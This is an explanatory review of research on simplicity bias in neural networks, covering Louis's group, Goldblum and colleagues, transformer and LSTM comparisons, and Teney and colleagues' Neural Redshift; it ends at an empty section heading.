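# Research Extending Ard Louis's Findings on Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks

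## What Louis's group claimed

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable factors called weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed nonlinear function called the activation function. Common choices are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which reduces the error step by step, using a small part of the data each time.

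Simplicity bias is a neural network's tendency to represent simple functions rather than complex ones. Ard Louis, a theoretical physicist at the University of Oxford, and his group argue that networks have this bias before any training, and that it largely explains why trained networks work on data they were not trained on.

### The puzzle

Large networks usually have far more weights than training examples. Classical statistics suggests that they should therefore overfit, because a model with so much freedom can match its training examples in many ways, including ways that fit accidental details and fail on new examples. An overfitted network has low training error (the share of training examples it gets wrong) but high test error (the share it gets wrong among examples held back from training). Yet large networks routinely achieve low values of both. The statistician Leo Breiman asked in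 1995 why they do not overfit. Thirty years later, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) still saw no consensus on the answer in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the Louis group's fullest statement of its case.

The group puts the question in terms of functions. In a classification task, a function is the list of labels that a network gives to a fixed set of training and test inputs. Two settings of the weights that produce the same labels count as one function. With C classes and T test inputs, C^T functions fit the training data perfectly, and nearly all of them do badly on the test inputs.

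Neural networks can learn functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) describes an experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues put random labels on a standard set of photographs. The networks memorized the random labels and did not need much longer than for the correct ones. An explanation of generalization therefore has to show why networks trained on real labels learn functions that generalize well.

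### Measuring simplicity

The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that outputs it. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a very short program, while a random string of the same length almost certainly has none much shorter than itself. Switching to another language changes K by at most a constant. No procedure can compute K in general, but the length of any program that outputs the object is an upper limit on K.

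In practice the group uses Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity, based on a 1976 compression algorithm that reads through a string and builds a dictionary of its distinct patterns. For a string of n symbols, LZ complexity is log2(n) times the number of patterns, averaged over a forward and a backward reading. A string of identical symbols gets the value log2(n). LZ complexity can be high even for strings that a short program can print, such as the digits of π. Valle Pérez and colleagues obtained similar results with other measures, including the size of the smallest logical formula for a function.

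A Boolean function takes zeros and ones as inputs and returns a single 0 or 1. It can be written as a string by listing every combination of inputs in numerical order and recording the output for each. With two inputs, the function that returns 1 exactly when the inputs differ becomes 0110. Seven inputs have 2^7 = 128 combinations, so each function is a string of 128 symbols, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such functions. Their LZ complexity ranges from 7, for the two constant functions, to roughly 180.

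### The bound

The central quantity is the prior over functions, P(f): the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the particular function f. To estimate it, one draws weights at random, records which function results, repeats this many times and counts. No training takes place. The group's claim is that

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b), approximately,

where K(f) stands for the LZ complexity of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network and the complexity measure but not on f. A steady increase in complexity thus lowers the ceiling on probability exponentially.

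The formula comes from *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018), which is about maps in general. The formula builds on an older result about universal computers that run random programs. A given program of l bits occurs with probability 2^−l, so outputs with short programs are common. Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that the probability of an output x equals 2^−K(x) up to a constant factor.

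Dingle and colleagues extended half of this to ordinary maps. Anyone who has the map can run it on every input, count how often each output occurs, and give shorter code words to more common outputs. An output x with probability P(x) gets a code word of about −log2 P(x) bits. The map and the code word together describe the output, so K(x) cannot exceed the length of the code word by much more than the length of the map's description. If the map is simple, its description is negligibly short, and P(x) can be at most about 2^−K(x). The constants a and b account for the unknown terms and the errors of the LZ measure.

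The map must also be nonlinear, have many outputs and have many more inputs than outputs. Dingle and colleagues found the predicted pattern in RNA folding, a model of circadian rhythms and a model of financial trading. In a map built from a large random matrix, which is not simple to describe, some outputs were much more likely than others, but their probability was unrelated to their complexity.

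The result is only an upper bound on a function's probability, so a simple function can still be rare. In one example from Mingard and colleagues, the five-input function whose output string repeats 1001 eight times never appeared in 10^8 random draws. The bound also doesn't show whether simple functions are more likely in total than complex ones, since complex functions may be vastly more numerous.

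Valle Pérez and colleagues applied the argument to networks by treating the weights as the input of a map and the function as its output. They sampled up to 10^10 sets of weights for a ReLU network with seven Boolean inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. Some functions appeared many times, although a repeat would have been almost impossible if all 2^128 functions were equally likely. Every high-probability function had low LZ complexity. This was a correlation, because the experimenters could not vary the strength of the bias. Some other property of networks might therefore have explained their good performance, as Mingard and colleagues later conceded.

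### Turning the bias down

The 2025 paper gets around this problem by using tanh networks, whose prior depends on the spread of the weights. The experimenter draws the weights from a bell curve, and the spread is its standard deviation, scaled to the width of each layer. Similar inputs give similar outputs when the spread is small, but when it is large, a deep tanh network becomes chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until the outputs are unrelated. In the limit of infinite width, depth and spread, all functions become equally likely. The spread has little effect on the prior of a ReLU network.

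Mingard and colleagues used a tanh network with seven Boolean inputs and ten layers of 40 units. They took 10^8 random draws at each of several spreads between 1 and 8. At spread 1, the prior P(f) closely resembled that of a ReLU network. As the spread rose, P(f) fell less steeply with complexity.

They then trained networks that started from spread 1 or spread 8. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until its training error was zero, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, which leaves ample room to overfit. They used a variant of SGD that returns more often to the examples the network gets wrong, because plain SGD often failed to reach zero training error on Boolean tasks. For each target function, they trained 1,000 times, starting from new random weights each time.

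On simple targets, the spread-8 networks had much higher test error than the spread-1 networks. They usually learned functions more complex than the target, while the spread-1 networks most often learned functions simpler than the target. Both did poorly on very complex targets. A learner that picked at random among all functions that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target.

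Test error also rose with the spread and the number of layers on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). For MNIST, the group also tested networks with random weights, and a larger spread again made complex functions more probable.

A larger spread of initial weights changes both the prior and the starting point of training. ReLU networks help separate the two effects because their prior does not change with the spread. With cross-entropy loss, the error measure used in the main experiment, the spread made little difference to how well ReLU networks generalized, which fits the group's interpretation. With mean squared error, however, ReLU networks also generalized badly at large spreads. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to solutions that separate the two classes by only a small margin. The initial weights can therefore harm generalization without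 changing the prior, so the group's argument rests mainly on the cross-entropy results.

One referee also criticised the experiment's small scale, calling the set-up "extremely unrealistic" in Nature Communications' *Peer Review File*. The group replied that a network able to express all 2^128 functions can easily overfit, so the full puzzle still applies. They added that calculations for infinitely wide networks gave very similar results.

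### Why a weak bias fails

At spread 8 the bias is weaker but still large. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. A sample of 10^8 draws can't measure the tiny probabilities involved, so the estimate relies on extrapolating from the complexities that appeared in the sample. An advantage that large looks as if it should prevent overfitting, but the networks still overfit.

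The reason lies in how many complex functions there are. Each extra bit of program length doubles the number of possible programs, so the number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. In the University of Oxford's *Deep neural networks and Occam's razor*, Louis points out that half of all strings of a given length can be compressed by at most one bit. What matters for overfitting is therefore the distribution over complexity, P(K): the probability that a random-weight network computes some function of complexity K, summed over all such functions. If P(f) falls as 2^(−αK), then

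P(K) ≈ 2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

With α = 1 the two factors cancel, and every level of complexity is about equally likely. With α below 1, complex functions win.

Suppose α is 0.8, and compare two levels of complexity 100 bits apart. Each function at the simpler level is 2^80 times as likely as each function at the more complex level, a factor of about 10^24. But there are 2^100 times as many functions at the more complex level, so as a group they are about a million times as likely as the simpler ones.

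The measured distributions followed this pattern, with P(K) nearly flat at spread 1 and rising steeply towards complex functions at spread 8. Mingard and colleagues also discarded every learned function above a chosen level of complexity. For the learner that picked at random, test error climbed as they raised that limit beyond the complexity of the target. The limit made little difference for the spread-1 network, because it rarely produced complex functions.

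The group's claim therefore concerns both the strength and the direction of the bias. Too strong a bias would also do harm, because complex functions would be hard to find even when the data require them. The group could not strengthen the bias much, so its experiments test only the effects of weakening it.

### Three claims open to test

Valle Pérez and colleagues concluded that many kinds of network should show the bias, because a network's design enters the bound only through a and b, and the procedure "read in the weights, then evaluate the network on every input" is short to describe for any reasonable design. They found a similar correlation in a convolutional network, a type designed for images, on 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. The theory gives the form that a bias will take if there is one, but it does not prove that a given map is biased. The tanh networks at spread 8 show that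 the strength of the bias can vary, though Mingard and colleagues regard such settings as untypical of practice. They are concerned with why networks generalize at all rather than why one design does better than another.

The group also claims that the bias matches real data. This needs separate evidence, because the "no free lunch" theorems imply that no learner beats guessing on average over all possible targets, so a bias towards simplicity helps only where the targets are simple. As indirect evidence, Mingard and colleagues cite estimates that MNIST images, with 784 pixels each, vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, and that CIFAR-10 images vary along about 35 out of 3,072. These estimates indicate a good deal of structure but do not measure Kolmogorov complexity. Louis goes further in his Oxford commentary and suggests that the bias must mirror something deep about the structure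 of the natural world, which for now is a conjecture.

The remaining claim is that the bias survives training. P(f) describes networks with random weights, but people use trained networks. The group holds that SGD finds each function with roughly the probability it would have if one drew weights at random and kept only the draws that fit the training data. Valle Pérez and colleagues made this an explicit assumption, and the group's later paper "Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?" compared the two sets of probabilities directly. In 2025 Mingard and colleagues multiplied the P(K) of random-weight networks by an estimate of how likely functions of each complexity are to fit the training examples. The result was close to the distribution of complexities in networks trained with SGD. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, averaged about 0.3 between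 prediction and outcome, compared with more than 2 between the trained spread-1 and spread-8 networks. They allow that SGD may add useful biases of its own. If those biases mostly determine which functions SGD finds, P(f) explains little about trained networks, however steeply it falls with complexity.

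## Goldblum, Finzi, Rowan and Wilson: simple data and models that prefer it

Louis's group had only indirect evidence that the bias of neural networks matches real data. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi, Rowan and Wilson, all at New York University, look for that match directly and extend the claim about the bias to language models. They posted the paper as a preprint in 2023 and published it as a position paper at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that real-world data and neural networks share a preference for low Kolmogorov complexity, so one flexible model can learn many unrelated tasks. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Wilson restated this as advice for building general-purpose learners, which should allow a very wide range of functions but favour those with low Kolmogorov complexity.

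### No free lunch and compressible data

Goldblum, Finzi, Rowan and Wilson argue against a common reading of the no free lunch theorems, that each problem needs its own specially designed learner. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that every learner's accuracy on unseen examples is 50% when averaged over all ways of sorting the examples into two classes.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a theorem of this kind by counting. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible labels, and a learner has seen the labels of m inputs. Then k^(n−m) functions fit what it has seen. For any unseen input, k^(n−m−1) of those functions give each possible label, so the training data favour no label over any other. In an extreme case from Goldblum and colleagues, a learner that treats all sequences as equally likely must still give even odds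 on the next symbol after seeing a million 1s in a row.

They object to the averaging because nearly all possible labelings are incompressible, while real data are not. At most about one binary string in 500,000 has a description 20 bits shorter than itself. But the compression program bzip2 shrank a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, counting the program needed to decompress it. When the experimenters shuffled the same data at random, the compressed size was 837 megabytes, so some of the saving came from structure in the data rather than from a wasteful file format.

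A trained network can also be used to compress labels. The network gives each possible label a probability p, and a standard coding method then stores the correct label in about −log2 p bits, so a confident correct prediction takes almost no space. The full description consists of these codes, the network's compressed weights and about 2.5 kilobytes of program code. For most of the tables Goldblum and colleagues tried, and for the photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this description was much shorter than the plain list of labels. This is better evidence than Louis's group had that real tasks are simple, since it puts an upper limit on Kolmogorov complexity itself. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that no such experiment can prove this for all real data.

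### A no free lunch theorem about complexity

The same accounting yields their own version of the theorem. Cross entropy, CE, is the average of −ln p over the correct labels, measured in units called nats. Guessing evenly among C classes gives ln C. If the n labels are random, then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier p satisfies

CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K(p) + 2 log2 K(p) + log2(1/δ) + c),

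where K(p) is the classifier's Kolmogorov complexity in bits and c is a constant that depends on the programming language.

The proof uses a compression argument. A classifier with low cross entropy can be used to give a short description of the labels, by describing the classifier and then encoding the labels with its predicted probabilities. But random labels almost certainly have no short description, because there are C^n possible labelings and far too few short programs to describe more than a tiny fraction of them. Describing the classifier must therefore take about as many bits as the classifier saves in encoding the labels.

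For two classes, 10,000 random labels, a 1,000-bit classifier and 99% confidence, the bracket without c is 1,000 + 20 + 7 = 1,027 bits, or 0.07 nats per label. Cross entropy therefore cannot fall below about 0.62 nats, compared with 0.69 for guessing. With a million labels, the possible gain over guessing shrinks to 0.0007 nats.

The theorem concerns fit to the given labels, not performance on new ones. A classifier whose description is as long as the list of labels can still memorize them, as large networks did in Zhang's experiment.

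### Image networks on tables

For performance on new examples, Goldblum and colleagues use a different bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function h satisfies

R(h) ≤ training error + √((K_p(h) log 2 + log(1/δ)) / 2n),

where R(h) is the expected error on new examples, n is the number of training examples and the logarithms are natural. K_p is a variant of Kolmogorov complexity for languages in which no program is the beginning of another.

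For one function fixed in advance, the probability that its training error understates its true error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). To cover all functions at once, each function h gets a share 2^(−K_p(h)) of the permitted failure probability δ. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ·2^(−K_p(h)) and solving for ε gives the square root in the bound, which does not include the number of weights. Simple functions get larger shares and therefore tighter guarantees. For a function of 1,000 bits, the gap is at most 19 percentage points with 10,000 examples and 6 with 100,000, both at 99% confidence.

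To show how widely this applies, the experimenters took tables from unrelated fields, such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each row into a small image with one pixel per feature. They trained a convolutional network on the images. Such networks are designed to detect patterns among neighbouring pixels, but the placement of the pixels in these images had no meaning. The networks still classified the rows well, and the bound was close to the actual test error.

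The result is weaker evidence about networks than about data. To get short descriptions, the experimenters let the weights vary in only 250 to 2,000 random directions and then rounded them, which kept the functions simple by design. The experiment shows that simple functions fit these tables, even in a network built for something else, but not that ordinary training would have chosen those functions. The weighting 2^(−K_p(h)) is also a choice made for the proof, whereas Louis's P(f) is a measured property of random-weight networks.

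The same reasoning applies to choosing between models. Suppose someone tests 100 million models on 20,000 held-back examples and picks the best. If the 1% chance of error is split equally among the models, the formula as printed limits the gap between validation and test error to 2.4 percentage points at 99% confidence. The paper states 3.4%, which comes from dividing by n instead of 2n. Either limit is small enough to support the conclusion that an automatic procedure could choose among models without much overfitting.

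Goldblum and colleagues also built a single learner for small and large datasets. They combined GoogLeNet, a small image network, with a large vision transformer, and penalized use of the large one. The combination matched the better network on both CIFAR-10, where it scored 93.9%, and the much larger ImageNet, where it scored 81.1%. On CIFAR-100, it fell three points short of GoogLeNet. Because the researchers built in the preference for simplicity themselves, the experiment illustrates their recipe but does not test Louis's claim.

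### Language models before and after training

A language model gives probabilities for the next item in a sequence, so researchers can measure directly to which sequences it assigns higher probability. To test GPT-3, a trained model that OpenAI released in 2020, Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from formulas that combine the number 2 and the position i by addition, multiplication or integer division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They wrote each formula as a tree of operations and defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces it.

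The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as this complexity rose, and the largest version assigned simple sequences more probability than the smallest did. The pattern resembles the exponential bound on P(f), but it comes from a trained model. GPT-3's training text presumably contained many simple number sequences, so the test cannot separate an inbuilt bias from a learned one.

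The tests on GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, do separate them. The experimenters drew random weights, had the untrained network produce one of the 1,024 possible strings of ten binary symbols, and repeated this a million times. They measured a string's complexity as the length of the shortest block that gives the string when repeated, which is 1 for 0000000000 and 2 for 0101010101. Strings with short blocks were exponentially more frequent. Untrained networks could also predict the next symbol better than chance when the string was repetitive, although their accuracy over all strings had to be exactly 50%.

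At length 100, the effect was tiny. The table shows the mean block length that Goldblum and colleagues report for 100,000 strings from each source.

| Source of strings | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |
| Uniform random strings | 98.36 | – |

The difference between untrained networks and uniform strings is statistically clear but only about a third of a symbol. Training lowered the mean by a further 37 to 52 symbols. The experiment supports the direction of Louis's claim, since language models with random weights lean towards simple outputs, but about 99% of the measured preference for simplicity in trained GPT-2 came from training.

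The measurement may understate the bias of untrained models for two reasons. First, block length detects only exact repetition, so a string of 99 zeros followed by a 1 gets the maximum score of 100. Second, a mean over outputs reflects the distribution over complexity, P(K), more than the probability of any particular string. If 4 strings in 1,000 consisted of one repeated symbol, the mean would drop by about 0.4, roughly the observed amount, yet uniform sampling would produce such a string with probability 2^(−99). Untrained models could therefore be strongly biased toward individual simple strings even if their typical outputs are almost as complex as random ones.

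### Random transformers and LSTMs

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are transformers, the design behind most current language models. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022), Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues had already compared random-weight transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. Several of these researchers also worked at Oxford, and they thank Louis for discussions.

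They measured sensitivity, which is the probability that flipping one randomly chosen bit of a random input changes the output. A constant function has sensitivity 0, and a typical random function has about 1/2. Parity, the function that computes whether the number of ones is odd or even, has the maximum sensitivity of 1.

With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, transformers mostly computed functions of very low sensitivity. LSTMs computed functions with clearly higher sensitivity, though still lower than that of random functions. With the smaller initial weights used in practice, both had low sensitivity, but that of transformers was lower. Three other measures, including the size of the smallest logical formula, correlated with sensitivity. So the bias extends to architectures that Louis's group had not tested, but its strength varies with the architecture and the weights.

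Whether a result supports a simplicity bias can depend on the measure of simplicity. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity, yet a very short program computes it. Among 10 million random LSTMs with five-bit inputs, about 1 in 30,000 computed parity, some 140,000 times the rate expected if all 2^32 functions were equally likely. This counts against a simplicity bias if simplicity means low sensitivity, but in favour of one if it means low Kolmogorov complexity. None of 10 million transformers computed parity, which does not contradict Louis's bound either, because the bound allows simple functions to be rare.

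The contrast remained after training. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on 40-bit inputs to compute the parity of just four of the bits. Transformers learned it almost perfectly, even when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong. LSTMs fitted all the training data but did no better than chance on new inputs. When the target was the parity of all 40 bits, only the LSTMs generalized.

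Bhattamishra and colleagues regard the bias of the random-weight networks as possibly related to the transformers' success, not as a direct explanation of it. They also report that trained transformers did not end up with lower sensitivity than LSTMs on two collections of film reviews. A follow-up, *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), finds that the preference for low sensitivity makes it harder for transformers to learn the correct function when the errors are in the inputs instead of the labels.

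### Simple in which language?

These experiments measure simplicity by formula length, block length and sensitivity, while Louis's group mostly uses LZ complexity. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg argues that no fact about simplicity itself justifies choosing one measure over another. His *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) examines Ray Solomonoff's 1964 scheme for ideal prediction, which considers every possible program and gives shorter ones exponentially more weight. Both Louis's group and Goldblum and colleagues invoke this scheme.

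Description length depends on the language. For any one object, one can choose two languages that make the constant by which they differ as large as one likes. One can also turn any probability distribution into a description language by giving likelier outcomes shorter codes. Every predictor therefore prefers what is simple in some language, so saying that a network has a simplicity bias is empty until someone specifies the language.

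Ebtekar and colleagues ask Goldblum and colleagues the same question: low complexity "relative to what, and why"? In one of their examples, a function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19, returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. The function x fits, and so does x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), which returns 9 for 0. Each belongs to a family of 361 functions, so the size of the family gives no reason to prefer x. Past success with simple functions gives no reason either, because expecting it to continue is another inference from seen cases to unseen ones. Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring program length relative to all the information a learner already has. They prove that a rival scheme can then do substantially better than Solomonoff's only if its code contains further information about the data.

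Sterkenburg applies the objection to Mingard and colleagues. He calls the match they found between networks' bias and LZ complexity "interesting and possibly significant", but sees no reason to treat it as an approximation to a universal standard of simplicity. He thinks the remaining work is to find out which kinds of data suit this particular bias.

The objection does not affect the measurements. LZ complexity and block length are defined without reference to neural networks, and random-weight networks might have shown no preference for low values of either. The objection instead weakens the inference from those measures to simplicity in general, which both groups rely on to explain why networks should suit real data. Compressing actual datasets, as Goldblum and colleagues did, can replace that inference with direct evidence for one type of data at a time.

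### Small weights and short programs

A recent theorem ties networks to Kolmogorov complexity without going through a stand-in such as LZ. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers looped transformers, which apply the same layers over and over with a growing memory and can therefore run any program. The weights are multiples of a fixed step, up to a maximum size. The weight norm measures their overall size; if each weight is −1, 0 or 1 steps, it amounts to the number of nonzero weights. Musat proves that the smallest norm with which such a network can compute a function f approaches

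K(f) / log2 K(f)

as K(f) grows. For a function with a shortest program of a million bits, this comes to about 50,000 nonzero weights.

The proof translates networks into programs and programs into networks. Listing the positions of a network's N nonzero weights describes the network in about log2 N bits per weight, so a network with few nonzero weights gives a short program. Conversely, the pattern of zero and nonzero weights can store about log2 N bits per nonzero weight, which is enough to write a program into the network and run it.

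This partly answers Sterkenburg's objection, because the link holds for Kolmogorov complexity in any standard language. The constant from switching languages becomes negligible as K(f) grows, but it can still matter for a particular function of limited complexity, and the objection still applies in that case.

The theorem concerns norm minimization, not random weights. It is relevant to weight decay, a common training technique that steadily shrinks the weights, but it covers only the best possible solution, which training may not reach. Musat also studied looped networks of growing size with independently drawn random weights, and the results were partly negative. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, the chance of a small norm approaches zero; if it stays finite, almost no network ever produces any output. Musat contrasts this with the positive findings of Louis's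 group for networks without loops, and leaves open whether large looped networks with many nonzero random weights might favour short programs in some other way.

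## Teney and colleagues: the bias depends on the architecture

Louis's group expected most reasonable designs to share the simplicity bias, but the comparison of transformers with LSTMs showed that its strength varies. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of a network that produce the bias. They found that networks with the same architecture and random weights nearly all have about the same complexity, which they call the architecture's preferred complexity. This complexity is low for the most common designs and high for some others, so they conclude that neural networks have no inherent simplicity bias.

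### Measuring random-weight networks

Teney and colleagues mostly test multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a basic design in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. Each network takes two numbers and returns one. They draw the weights uniformly from a range commonly used to start training, multiplied by a factor that they vary. They then evaluate the network on a 64 × 64 grid of points between −1 and 1 and plot the 4,096 outputs as shades of grey, which gives a picture of the function.

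They score each picture in three ways. Fourier analysis breaks it into waves, and the first score is the average frequency of the waves, weighted by their strength:

C(f) = Σ |f̃(k)| · ‖k‖ / Σ |f̃(k)|,

where ‖k‖ is the frequency of a wave and |f̃(k)| its strength. A gentle slope scores low and a picture that looks like static scores high. The second score uses polynomials instead of waves, and their order instead of frequency. For the third, the experimenters round the outputs to ten levels and apply Lempel-Ziv compression, as Louis's group did with Boolean functions.

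The three scores agreed closely. But different functions can have the same average frequency. For example, a wave of strength 3 at frequency 1 plus a wave of strength 1 at frequency 9 scores 3, the same as one wave at frequency 3. Teney and colleagues checked that the strengths in random-weight networks always formed a single peak, which makes such ambiguity unlikely here.

### What raises and lowers complexity

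The table shows how Teney and colleagues found each component to affect random-weight MLPs.

| Component | Effect on complexity |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Low at every depth and weight size |
| GELU, Swish, SELU (ReLU-like functions) | Low, rising slightly with depth or weight size |
| Tanh, Gaussian, sine | Rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| Layer normalization | Removes the effect of weight size |
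| Residual connections | Very low for all activation functions, at any depth |
| Multiplicative interactions | Raise it, even with ReLU |
| Width | None |

ReLU is stable because doubling its input doubles its output, so larger weights and offsets stretch the function without changing its shape. Tanh is almost a straight line for small inputs and almost a step for large ones, and a sine passes through more cycles as its input grows. Layer normalization rescales the numbers in a layer to a fixed mean and variance, which cancels the effect of the weights' size. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the signal can bypass the nonlinear function. Multiplicative interactions multiply internal values by one another. Attention, which transformers use to combine information from different positions, is one such interaction, so transformers contain some parts that raise complexity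 and others that lower it.

Virtually all ReLU networks with random weights had low complexity. ReLU networks can represent complex functions, but only with precisely adjusted weights. Teney and colleagues showed this by training networks to reproduce a photograph and then shuffling the weights within each layer. The ReLU networks returned to low complexity. Networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations kept some of their complexity, because it depended partly on the overall size of the weights, which shuffling doesn't change.

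To test whether the same parts matter in transformers, they took GPT-2 with random weights, prompted it with one random token (a word or piece of a word), and had it generate 100 tokens. The standard design, which uses GELU, produced fairly simple sequences. Replacing GELU with ReLU made them simpler, while tanh, sine and SELU made them more complex, even though SELU had behaved much like ReLU in the MLPs.

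Teney and colleagues chose the most likely token at every step. This turns a slight preference into a certainty, and a fixed rule easily produces loops, so the sequences are simpler than if the tokens were drawn according to their probabilities. Goldblum and colleagues instead measured the frequency of two-symbol strings with short repeating blocks. Both experiments found that untrained GPT-2 has a bias towards simplicity, but their results cannot be combined into one estimate of its strength.

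### A network without the bias

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for any frequency. It adds up sine waves of fixed frequencies, and training adjusts only the strength and phase of each wave. With random weights, its output looks like static.

Teney and colleagues trained a network with the Fourier design on 40% of the pixels of a 64 × 64 photograph. It reproduced those pixels perfectly, but its predictions for the rest looked essentially random. Ordinary MLPs filled the gaps with smooth areas or finer patterns, depending on their activation function. Drawing random weights until a network fits the training data can produce good solutions with an ordinary MLP, but it did not with the Fourier design.

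This result supports Louis's explanation of generalization but contradicts the idea that every network has the bias. The Fourier network fails to generalize even though it has adjustable weights and a nonlinear function and is trained by gradient descent.

### From random weights to trained networks

If preferred complexity matters after training, a network that prefers high complexity should do better on a target that changes rapidly. Teney and colleagues tested this with modular addition. The inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depends on whether the remainder of their sum divided by M is at most M/2. As the sum grows, the label switches back and forth, faster when M is smaller.

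ReLU networks learned the task for M = 10, but for M = 7 and M = 4 they failed on new examples even though they could fit the training data perfectly. With tanh, Gaussian and sine functions, the researchers multiplied the input of each activation function by a constant, the prefactor, to raise the preferred complexity. Some of these networks learned all three versions. For Gaussian functions, the best prefactor grew as M fell. Networks with some other activation functions failed at every prefactor, so the right level of complexity helps but is not enough.

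"Complex" here means high in frequency, not high in Kolmogorov complexity. A program for M = 4 doesn't need to be longer than one for M = 10. ReLU's failure therefore shows a bias toward slowly varying functions, which the short program did not overcome. Louis's bound allows this because it is only an upper limit.

Teney and colleagues use the prefactor to avoid the side effects of larger weights, but it also multiplies the gradients, so it may change the course of training as well as the prior. A further experiment, which they describe as preliminary, helps to separate these two effects. They trained networks first on high-frequency waves and then on lower-frequency ones. The high frequencies lingered at first, especially with tanh, but eventually disappeared. A complex starting point therefore did not make the final function complex, which suggests that the architecture matters more than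 the function from which training starts.

### Two meanings of simplicity bias

Teney and colleagues' claim that networks have no inherent simplicity bias does not directly contradict Louis's, because the two groups measured different things. Louis's bound concerns P(f), the probability of one particular function. Preferred complexity describes the typical random-weight network, so it depends on P(K), the distribution over complexity.

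A distribution can favor simple functions individually and still produce mostly complex ones. As an invented example, suppose there are 2^K functions at each complexity K from 0 to 20, and P(f) is proportional to 2^(−K/2). The simplest function is then 2^10 = 1,024 times as likely as each of the most complex. It comes up about once in 3,500 draws, compared with once in 2.1 million if all functions were equally likely. But with α = 1/2 in the formula for P(K), the total probability of each level is proportional to 2^(K/2), so 82% of draws have a K of 16 or more.

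This network has a simplicity bias in Louis's terms, even though it has a high preferred complexity in Teney's. So if a typical tanh network produces a complex picture, its bias is too weak to make typical functions simple, as in the spread-8 networks of Mingard and colleagues, but P(f) need not be flat.

The two groups also describe ReLU-like networks differently. Teney and colleagues found almost no variation in complexity among random-weight ReLU networks, while the ReLU-like tanh network of Mingard and colleagues had a nearly flat P(K). This may be because Teney and colleagues used smooth functions of two inputs, which change little between neighbouring grid points, whereas the Boolean functions of seven inputs that Mingard and colleagues used can change between any two neighbouring points.

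Five years before *Neural Redshift*, Yang and Salman (2019) directly challenged the idea that the bias in P(f) is universal. In *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, they repeated the experiment of Valle Pérez and colleagues with 10,000 random-weight networks of each type. One function accounted for more than 10% of the ReLU networks, but no function appeared twice among networks with large weights and erf, an S-shaped activation similar to tanh. The erf result is weak evidence against a bias on its own, because 10,000 networks are too few to detect differences in probability among functions that are all much rarer than 1 in 10,000.

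Their calculation for infinitely wide networks is stronger. It breaks a function whose inputs are each −1 or 1 into products of those inputs. The degree of a product is the number of inputs in it. In a 32-layer erf network with large weights, all products of odd degree had the same expected strength and those of even degree vanished. If its output is reduced to two values, such a network is equally likely to compute any odd function, meaning one whose output flips when all its inputs flip. P(f) is therefore flat across the odd functions, and the network has no simplicity bias apart from the restriction to them.

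Yang and Salman also proved that wide MLPs always have a weak simplicity bias. The expected strength of a single product never rises with its degree, as long as even and odd degrees are considered separately. But complex products can still outweigh simple ones in total because there are many more of them. With 128 inputs, there are 128 products of degree 1 and 341,376 of degree 3. P(f) and P(K) differ in the same way.

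Louis's group accepts that the bias can vanish, since its own tanh experiment relies on weakening it. The group partly answers the objection by saying that Mingard and colleagues address the first-order question of why networks generalize at all, rather than the second-order question of what makes one working design better than another. Many differences between activation functions at ordinary weight sizes fall under the second-order question.

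The distinction does not cover every case, however. The Fourier network bears on the first-order question because it fits its training data and fails everywhere else. Tanh networks with very large weights also bear on that question. In both cases generalization disappears along with the bias, as Louis's explanation predicts. These cases show that weights and nonlinear units do not automatically produce the bias. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLU, residual connections and layer normalization became popular partly because researchers kept the designs that worked on real data, and these happened to favour simple functions.

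### Learning a better activation function

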